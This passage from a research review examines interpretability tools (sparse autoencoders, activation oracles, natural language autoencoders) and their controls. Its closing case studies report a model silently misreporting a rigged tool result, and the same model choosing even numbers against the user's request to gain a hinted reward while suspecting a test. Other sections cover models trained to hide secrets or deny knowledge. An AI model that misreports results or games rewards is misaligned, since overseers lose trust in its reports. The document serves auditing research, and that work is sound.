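Both of these papers are now history. Since 2023, researchers have mostly stopped labelling single neurons and label the features of sparse autoencoders instead. These are networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the equations for an activation x:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

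x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The first line computes the strength of every feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second line adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, to rebuild the activation as x̂. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of training, which minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣf. The second term penalises active features, so typically fewer than 1% of features are active at once.

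Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. Kim and colleagues give the examples of a feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and one that is active on misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve". As Šekrst and Geld point out, the training objective does not reward readable features, so the labels have to be written after training, by much the same procedure as for neurons. A typical dictionary has 16,384 to 262,144 features, which is too many to label by hand.

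Researchers have also replaced simulation with tests that need less compute. In detection, a model reads the label and a text and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the text. In fuzzing, the model reads the label and a text with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent scores look much better than those of 2023, but some are on a different scale. Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label 200 features from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and had a separate copy use each label to sort 100 texts into active and inactive. The copy was right 90% of the time for the best-known type of autoencoder they tested. This isn't comparable with a correlation of 0.147, because guessing gets 50% right when half the texts are active. The active texts covered a range of strengths, which is better than using only the strongest.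 But the inactive texts were random, and random texts seldom include the near misses that expose a label that is too broad.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a harder test. It includes texts from every quartile of a feature's activity, as well as texts where the feature is inactive, some of which activate a similar feature. Two models from different companies also write labels and test each other's.

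A simple rule can also score well on some tests without reading the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website for such features. The active examples are 17 tokens long, and the strongest activation is almost always in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked got a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the labels got 0.838.

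The 0.979 depends on Chen's reconstruction of the marks, which the website had not stored. When the marks on inactive texts were placed at random, the rule scored 0.880 and beat the language models in only 523 of 1,001 tests. The models also showed no sign of using the position. In the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer, they rarely chose that answer. The labels may well have produced the score of 0.838, but the score alone is not enough to establish this.

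The same problem affects the data from 2023. OpenAI's files list each neuron's top texts first, and Chen found that a rule predicting activity throughout the first five texts reached a correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons. GPT-4's simulator had reached 0.160. (Chen chose this rule after looking at the data, which flatters it.)

Shuffling the labels among the features is a clearer test. A commercial model called Jev used the labels to predict the activity of 49 features on ordinary text, cut at random places so that position could not help. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Because the texts were the same in both cases, the labels must carry information about their features, though a correlation of 0.331 leaves much of the activity unexplained.

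Kim and colleagues object that language models now both write and grade the labels, with no correct label to compare against. The objection holds for the labels but less for the grading, because the recorded activations still determine which answers count as right. Kim and colleagues' system compares labels from three models on three scores, then has people inspect the doubtful cases. They concede that models may agree because they share a bias.

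### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions that had random weights. As a further control, they kept the trained model but replaced each input token with noise, drawn anew every time the token appeared. They then used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to label 100 features from each autoencoder and perform the fuzzing test.

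The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above a wrongly marked one, with 0.5 being chance. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. The test can therefore give chance-level scores, but random weights alone aren't enough to produce them.

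In one of the random networks, a feature was active on the word "small", and its label began "Adjectives describing size". That label is too broad, because one of the feature's top texts contrasts large dogs with small ones, and the feature was active only on "small". A random network can have such a feature because it still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, and an autoencoder can pick those numbers out.

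The control matters because people use labels as evidence of what a model has learned, and a score that a random network also gets is not such evidence. The conclusion applies to average scores, and Heap and colleagues leave open that autoencoders find more in trained networks. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over tokens, using the entropy −Σq log q, where q is the share of the activity on each token. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both a wide spread and a good score. Features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

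Heap and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Bricken and others (2023), in which label scores separated a trained one-layer network from a random one. In Heap and colleagues' own tests, the gap was also larger in the smallest models and narrowed as the models grew. The control doesn't always give the same result, so researchers need to run it for the model and score they are using.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a related control, in which they kept the trained network and made part of the autoencoder random. When they held each feature's direction close to a random starting point, the labels scored 0.88, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. This constraint was loose, since it required a cosine similarity of only 0.8 or more, and a direction could still have a similarity of 0.6 to another, learned direction. When they instead fixed the part that decides which texts activate a feature,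 only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so the score evidently depends heavily on learning when a feature should be active.

The partly random autoencoder also matched the normal one on a test of interventions (0.73 against 0.72), in which the experimenter edits features to change one of the model's answers but not another, for example to make it place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for the city. An intervention can therefore show that a set of features can change an answer without showing that the model itself computes with those features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) distinguishes three claims about a feature for sentiment: that it predicts sentiment, that it can steer sentiment, and that the model itself uses it to judge sentiment. Researchers who use labelled features to check other descriptions, such as the text of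 an NLA, need to know which of these claims they have tested.

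## Second models that read activations: the input, the reader's own knowledge, or the internal state

A label for a neuron or a feature sums up its behaviour across many texts. To learn what a model (the target) represents at one point in one text, researchers can give an activation from that point to a second language model (the verbalizer) and ask it a question.

A verbalizer's correct answer can come from three sources: the target's input text, which the verbalizer may have inferred; the verbalizer's own knowledge; and information in the activation that neither of these could supply. We learn something about the target's state that we couldn't have learned without looking inside only when the answer comes from the third source.

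### Putting an activation into a prompt

After its first step, a language model works only on vectors, so an experimenter can insert a vector from elsewhere. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did this in 2024 with a method called Patchscopes. As Li and colleagues describe it, the experimenter takes the target's activation at the last token of a text and inserts it into a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is", which the verbalizer then completes. If the verbalizer is a copy of the target, it needs no training. In the usual evaluation, the experimenter inserts the activation at each layer of the verbalizer in turn and counts a success if any output contains the answer.

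In the same year, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering free-form questions about activations, and trained a verbalizer for it. Their examples paired questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" with conversations in which the assistant had been given an instruction, such as to act like a pirate. The verbalizer received the activations for all the tokens at one layer. Li and colleagues call this training method LIT, for Latent Interpretation Tuning.

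Activation oracles are LatentQA verbalizers with broader training. Karvonen and colleagues insert an activation v from the target at a placeholder token, where the oracle has its own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The fraction keeps only the direction of v, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives the result the same length as h. The method adds this scaled vector to h because replacing h altogether made the activations at the placeholders grow 100,000-fold during training.

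The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

- 64,000 questions about system prompts, taken from Pan and colleagues
- 336,000 yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive
- 600,000 exercises in predicting the words just before or just after the activations

A person with the text could answer nearly all of these questions, so the training mostly rewards an oracle for recovering text. For the yes/no questions, Karvonen and colleagues mostly supplied a single activation, because the whole sequence would let the oracle rebuild the text and answer from it. They wanted to know whether oracles trained this way could also report things that no text contained.

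### Secrets trained into a model

The main test used the twenty copies of Gemma-2-9B that each give hints about a different secret word but never state it. The experimenters sent a copy the message "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", collected its activations on that message, and asked the oracle "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks at activations.

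An accuracy of 21% is low, but no one could reach it from the text. As Torrielli and colleagues point out, the oracle's input without the activations would be identical for all twenty words, so any method would be right at most one time in twenty. The test also comes close to meeting the change condition, since only the secret varies and the oracle's answers vary with it. (Fine-tuning alters more of the network than steering does, so it is a blunter way of setting a state.)

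In a second task, the target had learned the user's gender and had learned to deny knowing it. The oracle named the gender correctly in about 97% of cases. In a third task, the target's prompt contained a secret instruction encoded in base64. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of examining the target's internals. This result is weaker evidence of access to the internal state, because base64 is a standard code and anyone with the prompt could decode it.

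The strongest text-only method, which has the model continue a user's message that begins "The secret is", beat the oracle on one of the three tasks. Karvonen and colleagues also tried an oracle on a description of the film *Her* that contained three errors among fourteen details. The oracle flagged three details as doubtful, two of them correctly, but asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well.

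An oracle can also read the difference between two models' activations. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same harmless prompt, which asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An automated auditor that received the oracle's descriptions could roughly name the fine-tuning topic and scored 2 out of 5, the same as an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. To score higher, the auditor had to notice that something was wrong with the advice. That may have been impossible for most of these models, since all but one behaved normally on other topics.

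### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues began their study of the older verbalizers, Patchscopes and LIT, with the benchmarks that earlier papers had used. These contain facts in six categories: a country's currency, the country a food comes from, an athlete's sport, an athlete's position, the company behind a product, and the constellation of a star. The target reads a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the verbalizer has to produce "dollar" from the target's activations. An answer counts as correct if it appears anywhere in the verbalizer's first 20 tokens.

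Li and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, each as both target and verbalizer. As a baseline, they gave the same model the text and the question in ordinary words, without activations. On Llama, this input-only baseline and LIT both averaged 0.64, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral, the baseline scored highest, at 0.68, against 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes. With Llama, LIT did significantly better than the baseline on athletes' sports and positions, but significantly worse on foods. The Patchscopes scores were unstable. Its Llama average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the experiment was run one step after another instead of on several processors at once.

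LIT received the activations but not the text, so any information it had about the text came from the activations. But a model without access to the target's internal state would score just as well, so a good score on these benchmarks is not evidence of privileged information.

### Recovering the text from the activations

If a verbalizer can recover the input text from an activation (text inversion), it can answer questions as any reader of that text would. To test how feasible inversion is, Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama to reconstruct passages from layer 15 activations, using 8.8 million passages from web searches.

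With the activations for every token, the copy rebuilt new texts almost word for word. It scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording. With only the last token's activation, the best score was 13, but the rebuilt text often kept the structure of the original. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

They then gave the rebuilt texts to an ordinary Llama and asked it the benchmark questions. It averaged 0.64 over the six categories with texts rebuilt from all the activations, again matching LIT, and about 0.3 with texts rebuilt from one activation. Patchscopes had reached 0.38, but with 32 attempts at each question.

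So text inversion could account for most of what the verbalizers achieved on these benchmarks. The experiment does not establish that verbalizers work this way, because a separate model did the inverting. Text inversion is also hard to detect, because the answer depends on the activation. If an experimenter swaps in an activation from a different text, the recovered text changes and so does the answer. The swap therefore doesn't show whether a verbalizer reads the state or recovers the text, which is why the change condition holds the text fixed.

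### Facts that only one of the models knows

Li and colleagues next looked for questions whose answers were not in the text. They invented people, each with a country of origin and favourite foods, drinks, sports, music and board games, and fine-tuned the target on biographies and interviews they wrote about them. The target's input then included a person's name but not the attribute in question, so the verbalizer had to get the answer from what the target had learned.

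Li and colleagues made three versions of the data. In the first, people's attributes fit the stereotypes associated with their names. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, while the input-only baseline scored 36% by guessing from names. In the second, the attributes were shuffled among the people so that names were no guide, and LIT fell to 3%. Li and colleagues report that when verbalizers read a target trained on the shuffled facts, their answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones. The answers apparently reflected a language model's usual associations with a name rather than what this target had learned. Patchscopes did better on shuffled sports and games, with 24% and 27%, probably because its many attempts covered much of a short list of possible answers. In the third version, the people and attributes were both made up, and both methods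 scored zero throughout.

A score of zero could mean that the facts were missing from the activations. To check, Li and colleagues built a larger version of the made-up data, with 200 people and at most ten values per attribute, so they could train a probe on the target's activations. The probe averaged about 0.25. They also varied which of the two models had learned the facts. The scores below are averages over the six attributes, and the first row comes from the smaller version of the data.

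| Target has learned the facts | Verbalizer has learned the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| No | Yes | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The last row is the strongest evidence against treating these scores as a measure of the target's knowledge. The target had no knowledge of these people, yet both methods scored as well as they did when it had the facts. Presumably the activation carried the person's name, and the verbalizer supplied the rest. With only ten values to choose from, some correct answers will have been luck, but luck doesn't explain why the scores follow the verbalizer's knowledge rather than the target's.

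The first row is weaker evidence because the probe's low score suggests that the activations barely encode the facts, at least in a form a simple classifier can read. Even a perfect verbalizer might therefore have done poorly.

A verbalizer from another model family could help avoid the problem, since it would at least have different knowledge. But when Li and colleagues had Ministral read Llama's activations, LIT scored 0.20 or less in every category of the original benchmark. They also ask what we should conclude if two verbalizers describe the same activation differently, since the method provides no way to tell which is right.

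### Controls for the text and the reader's knowledge

These results suggest two controls for any test of a verbalizer. One is an input-only baseline, which puts the same questions to a model that has the text but no activations. The other is to ask about facts that only the target has learned, and to confirm that the verbalizer can't produce the answers by itself. To find such facts without inventing people, Li and colleagues suggest using events from after the verbalizer's training data ends or choosing questions that the two models answer differently. If the target's activations then move the verbalizer towards the target's answer, the verbalizer is probably reading them.

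The secret-word task already meets all of these requirements, and the oracle's training included no fine-tuned models. Karvonen and colleagues also applied the controls to facts about people. They built their own version of the shuffled data, in which Ahmed Hassan might come from Italy and love jollof rice. The target's input was only "My name is Ahmed Hassan", and the oracle had to name one of his attributes. Accuracy for the open models was about 14%, compared with 5% for an untrained verbalizer. Accuracy for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%.

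These scores are low, but neither the text nor stereotypes can explain them, which makes them better evidence of access than 0.64 on the older benchmarks. It's unclear how high a score was possible. The fine-tuned targets answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes/no questions on the same facts, which is close to guessing. On the yes/no questions, the oracles for Llama and Qwen scored higher than the models they were reading.

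### Answers that are vague or false

Outside such tests, an oracle's answer may be too vague to be proven false. Jakkli and colleagues tried the published oracles on safety tasks in 2026. Torrielli and colleagues report that about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check, and other answers were specific but false.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, blame much of this on the training questions. The questions in LatentQA ask for details of a prompt that an activation may not contain, which trains the oracle to guess. To make new questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each of the target's chains of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also trained on text that the target had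 written, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers, and doubled the strength of the inserted vector.

To measure the effect, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a suite of eleven tests. Some tests check the oracle's answer against a recorded fact, such as the secret word, a number in an equation, or the answer the target would give if its reasoning were interrupted. In others, a language model judges whether a description is specific or obviously wrong. Bauer and colleagues warn that these judges are noisy. The judge for false claims also compares the description with the context the activation came from, so it may penalise a true claim about the state that the context doesn't support.

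All the changes together raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.435 above chance, and the new questions alone raised it to 0.310. False claims became more common at first, because more specific answers can be wrong in more ways, but the score for avoiding them then rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205 above chance, though many answers are still vague. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and expect natural language autoencoders to be a better starting point for training oracles.

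One test in the suite directly addresses text inversion. It gives the oracle activations from the same tokens in two different contexts, such as the words "so the answer is" after two different problems, and checks whether the descriptions differ meaningfully. An oracle that recovers only those four words will fail because it will describe both cases identically. The test rules out only this simplest kind of inversion, since an oracle that also recovers the earlier text would pass.

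A stricter baseline is a model trained the same way as the oracle but given all the preceding text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues ran this comparison once and found similar performance, though they consider the result too uncertain to be strong evidence. If the result held up, oracles would add little to monitoring a model whose text we can read. They could still help audit a model trained to hide something, because the same text is consistent with different secrets.

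Supplying more activations can also improve a reader's answers. Karvonen and colleagues' original oracle was asked to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to change course in its reasoning. Its explanations scored an average of 1.26 out of 5 when it read only the last activation, and 2.10 when it read activations from the last 50 tokens. The higher score beat Qwen3-8B's own when it answered the same question from the full text. The oracle also made fewer false claims when it had more activations. However, more activations also make it easier to recover the text, as Li and colleagues' near-perfect reconstructions show, so the improvement may come from the recovered text or from information about the model's internal state.

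Bauer and colleagues found that accuracy, a common score, can also hide what an oracle has picked up. On a test for sycophancy, meaning undue agreement with the user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "No". But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83. Oracles trained narrowly on tasks like this one could match a simple probe but never clearly beat it.

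### When repeated answers agree

An oracle gives an answer whether or not it has found anything, so users need a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Torrielli and colleagues compared five methods of estimating confidence in an answer on the secret-word task, using four oracles for two Qwen and two Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. They tested each method on 6,000 samples per oracle, combining 20 words, 100 messages to the target and three questions to the oracle.

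They judged each confidence in two ways. The first is whether it works as a probability, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They sorted the samples into ten bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of samples in bin b, n is the total, and 0 is perfect. The second is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures this, and 0.5 is again chance. The table gives the range over the four oracles.

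| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of the 20 candidate words | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among twenty sampled answers | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the answer word | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| A number that the oracle writes | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The confidence number that the oracle writes is useless for judging whether its answer is right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" on nearly every sample, and the larger Qwen oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. But when Torrielli and colleagues offered five labels from "very low" to "very high" and measured the probability of each, the probabilities differed between right and wrong answers. The oracle's own state evidently contains some information about its reliability that is missing from its written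 confidence.

Scoring the candidate words works best. It also raises accuracy to 53–65%, from 22–43% for the oracle's single most likely answer. Almost every wrong answer in free text named none of the twenty words. The oracle wrote "secret" or "password", often copying the word from its own question or from the message to the target. On those same samples, scoring the candidates found the right word 32% to 48% of the time, so the oracle often had some information about the secret that its written answer did not show. But an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of candidates to score.

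Without such a list, agreement among the oracle's answers is the best guide. Confidence is the share of the twenty answers that name the most common word. For the model hiding "blue", the oracle had rated two sampled answers at 100% each, while agreement gave the right one 75% and the wrong one 10%. The share works as a probability only if the sampling is random enough, which depends on the temperature setting. At a temperature of 0.3, the Gemma-2-9B oracle mostly repeated itself, which produced an ECE of 0.61. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 depending on the oracle, and five words with known answers were enough to choose it well. With no known answers, 1.0 is a safe default. Ten samples give most of the benefit.

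Agreement among answers can also serve as a filter. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time when given a single activation. When they kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained.

Agreement measures an oracle's consistency, which goes with truth on this task because the oracle's own knowledge doesn't favor any particular secret. When the oracle finds nothing in the activations, its answers tend to vary. But if one of the verbalizers that Li and colleagues trained on made-up people answers from its own knowledge, it could give the same false account of the target twenty times in a row, and the agreement would make the error look certain. The secret-word task can't reveal this kind of error, so its calibration figures don't apply to questions where the oracle's own knowledge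 already favors an answer.

Accuracy also varied widely among the words. The Qwen3-8B oracle's most common answer was right 83% of the time for "moon" and 12% for "rock". When Torrielli and colleagues adjusted confidence scores on ten of the words and tested them on the other ten, the results were usually worse than when they split the samples at random. For three of the four oracles, they also chose which layer to read by checking which one gave the most correct answers. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't run that check, and could easily pick a layer where the oracle is rarely right. For the larger Qwen model, the middle layer gave only 6% accuracy.

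## Natural language autoencoders and the findings checked by other methods

Researchers need questions whose answers they already know to train an activation oracle, so the questions are mostly limited to facts about a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train a natural language autoencoder (NLA) without questions. They train its verbalizer to write whatever text best lets the reconstructor rebuild the activation. According to Denamganaï, Chalnev independently proposed the same kind of method.

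An NLA also gets no hint about what the researcher hopes to find. Asking an oracle whether a model thinks the user is Russian suggests an answer, but when an NLA's description mentions Russian, it does so without being asked about it.

### Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor

Both parts start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer keeps all its layers and receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation. The researchers replace the usual vector for a placeholder token in the prompt with the activation, scaled by a fixed factor. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in all.

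The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, usually a middle or late one. For the published NLAs, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives layer 20 of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B and layer 53 of 80 for Llama-3.3-70B. The reconstructor reads the description inside another fixed prompt and computes an activation at the last token. Šekrst and Geld point out that the state of a model that has just read a description differs from the state of one that has read the original text. A learned affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by adding a vector) converts the first state into the second.

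If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt activation, the training minimises the loss

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation, averaged over many activations and sampled descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first rescale every activation to length 1.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They ask Claude to focus on what the model must be "thinking about" where the text ends. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions.

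Claude sees only the text, not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what another model might represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings persists through the rest of training. A finished NLA may sound as though it is describing a train of thought partly because it learned to write from these guesses.

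The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and learns to produce those that get a higher reward. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each description. Descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards, so the verbalizer becomes more likely to write similar ones. At the same time, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to match the original activations more closely.

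Nothing in the loss requires the descriptions to be readable. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs drifted into garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also subtract a penalty from the reward when the verbalizer strays from its earlier way of writing. The reward for a description is approximately

−log‖h − R(z)‖² − β · [log P(z | h) − log Q(z | h)]

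P is the probability that the verbalizer now gives to the description, Q is the probability that the warm-started verbalizer would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the bracketed term over sampled descriptions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains that this penalty discourages a model from favouring outputs that the reference model would not produce. If the verbalizer gives a garbled string a probability of 1 in 100 and the warm-started version would have given it 1 in a million, the bracketed term is log 10,000, or about 9.2. The term is 0 when both versions give a description the same probability.

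The penalty keeps the text readable, though its quality still declines steadily during training. Readable text could contain a code that only the reconstructor can decode. To check for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor evidently relies mostly on the words' ordinary meaning.

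### What a score of 0.7 means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. The score is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs this average and 1 for a perfect one. It is around 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. The score grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each tenfold increase in steps adds about the same amount.

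If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and an NLA reconstructs them with an average squared error of 0.15, its FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. This means the squared error is 70% lower than it would be if h̄ were the prediction for every activation. That is a good result, because all the information about each activation had to pass through a few hundred words.

The score measures squared distance between vectors, so 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements in the descriptions are true, or that they cover 70% of what the model represents. A state that matters a great deal to an overseer may hardly affect this distance. If a suspicion of being tested accounted for 0.5% of the variance, leaving it out of the description would lower the score from 0.7 to 0.695 at most. The rebuilt activations are also less close to the originals than 0.7 suggests, since the typical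 error is √0.3, or about 55%, of the typical distance between an activation and the average.

A higher FVE doesn't reliably identify the more informative NLA either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of the tasks, though differences between the models make this hard to interpret. Within each model, results improved as FVE rose, but sometimes only a little, as when the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on one classification task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tasks can be used to compare NLAs but not to show that an NLA adds anything to the text.

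Longer training can make an NLA less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and tracked their scores on a range of tests. Every score improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem without writing out the steps, while the reconstruction kept improving. Denamganaï reports that Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates in 95.7% of cases, and that Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good.

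Since the score can't settle whether a description is true, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for other evidence in each of their case studies.

### A rhyme planned in advance

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes. Given a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it already represents "rabbit" as a possible rhyme at the end of that line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same couplet to Opus 4.6 and applied an NLA at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely point of the verse. It also quoted a line about a white jacket that does not appear in the prompt.

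They then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers took the difference Δ between them as a steering direction. They added it to the model's real activation at the line break only:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

When α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The steering worked only about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

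The experiment confirms that a change at the line break can determine a rhyme several words later, and that the reconstructor can turn an edit in English into a vector with the corresponding effect. It is weaker evidence that Opus 4.6 had planned "rabbit", because a strong enough push towards "mouse" might displace any ending, planned or not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the vector may simply promote the word "mouse".

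They also tried replacing the original activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. It consistently made Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse" when they used an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. The evidence is therefore better for Haiku 3.5, where the plan and its layer had already been found without an NLA.

### Replies in Russian

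Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user who mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, which suggested that the word had not caused the switch. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often the descriptions mentioned a language in five such conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the eventual reply, well before the model wrote anything in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. According to the descriptions, the model had inferred from slight and misleading cues that the user was not a native English speaker.

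This suggested that the training data might include conversations in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the reply in the original language. A model trained on them would learn to infer the user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers searched the training data and found such conversations.

The training data are a good check because they existed before the NLA did, and the search could have found nothing. The early mentions of Russian are also hard to explain by text inversion, since they often appeared before any plausible cue in the text. However, finding the faulty examples supports a hypothesis about why the behaviour arose, and that hypothesis is compatible with several internal states. The examples could have trained the model to represent the user as Russian, or merely to prepare a Russian reply when it met certain phrases. A description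 that mentions Russian at the right time is roughly right in both cases. To confirm that the examples caused the switching, one would also have to train a model without them.

Even so, this is probably the most useful of the four findings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it is hard to think of a question to ask an oracle that would have led to the same observation.

### A tool that was off by one

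During safety testing of Opus 4.6, researchers noticed that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output when the result was surprising. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

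The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool, then returned to this answer instead of the tool's. They mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model registered the mismatch as it wrote the number and had not planned to deceive anyone.

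In the attribution graph for this case, features for a number ending in 91 were active on the original problem, before the tool had returned anything. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on both this earlier result and the tool's output, but more strongly on the earlier result.

The graph doesn't use the verbalizer or the reconstructor, so it is a more independent check than editing a description. It supports the account of where 491 came from. There is much less evidence for the reading of the model's attitude, because the model can favor a number ending in 91 over one ending in 92 whether or not it represents its report as deceptive. To test that reading, the researchers would need to measure deception separately and examine the earlier tokens. They concluded that no plan existed because the earlier descriptions don't mention the topic, but a description can omit something that the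 activation contains.

### A reward for even numbers

In the last of the four cases, the user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. The system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, included a line of code showing that even answers would earn a reward of 0.2. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas it always gave an odd number without this line.

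These two conditions alone show that the clue influenced the answer. The NLA descriptions also stated that the model knew even numbers earned a reward, suspected that its alignment was being tested, and was still weighing odd and even answers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description at the final character of the clue to say that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded. They computed the steering vector as before, but averaged it over five descriptions, and added it at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A random vector had less effect, and every answer was still a number.

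This is a better test than the rhyme test because the edit contained neither "odd" nor any particular number. The edit changed the description of the situation, and the model's choice changed accordingly. This is good evidence that the activation at this token influences how the model treats the clue.

However, the user had asked for an odd number, so a vector that made the model more obedient in general, or more wary of the system prompt, would have had the same effect. The researchers could test for obedience with a version of the task in which the clue rewards the number the user asks for. Turning that reward into a penalty should make the model less likely to comply, whereas a push towards obedience should not. Reversing the original task, so that the user asks for an even number and the clue rewards odd ones, would not be enough, because the edit should lead to more even answers whether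 the model has understood the penalty or has only become more obedient.

The behaviour also depends on the size of the reward and on small details of the computation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The edit does not test the claim that the model suspected it was being evaluated.

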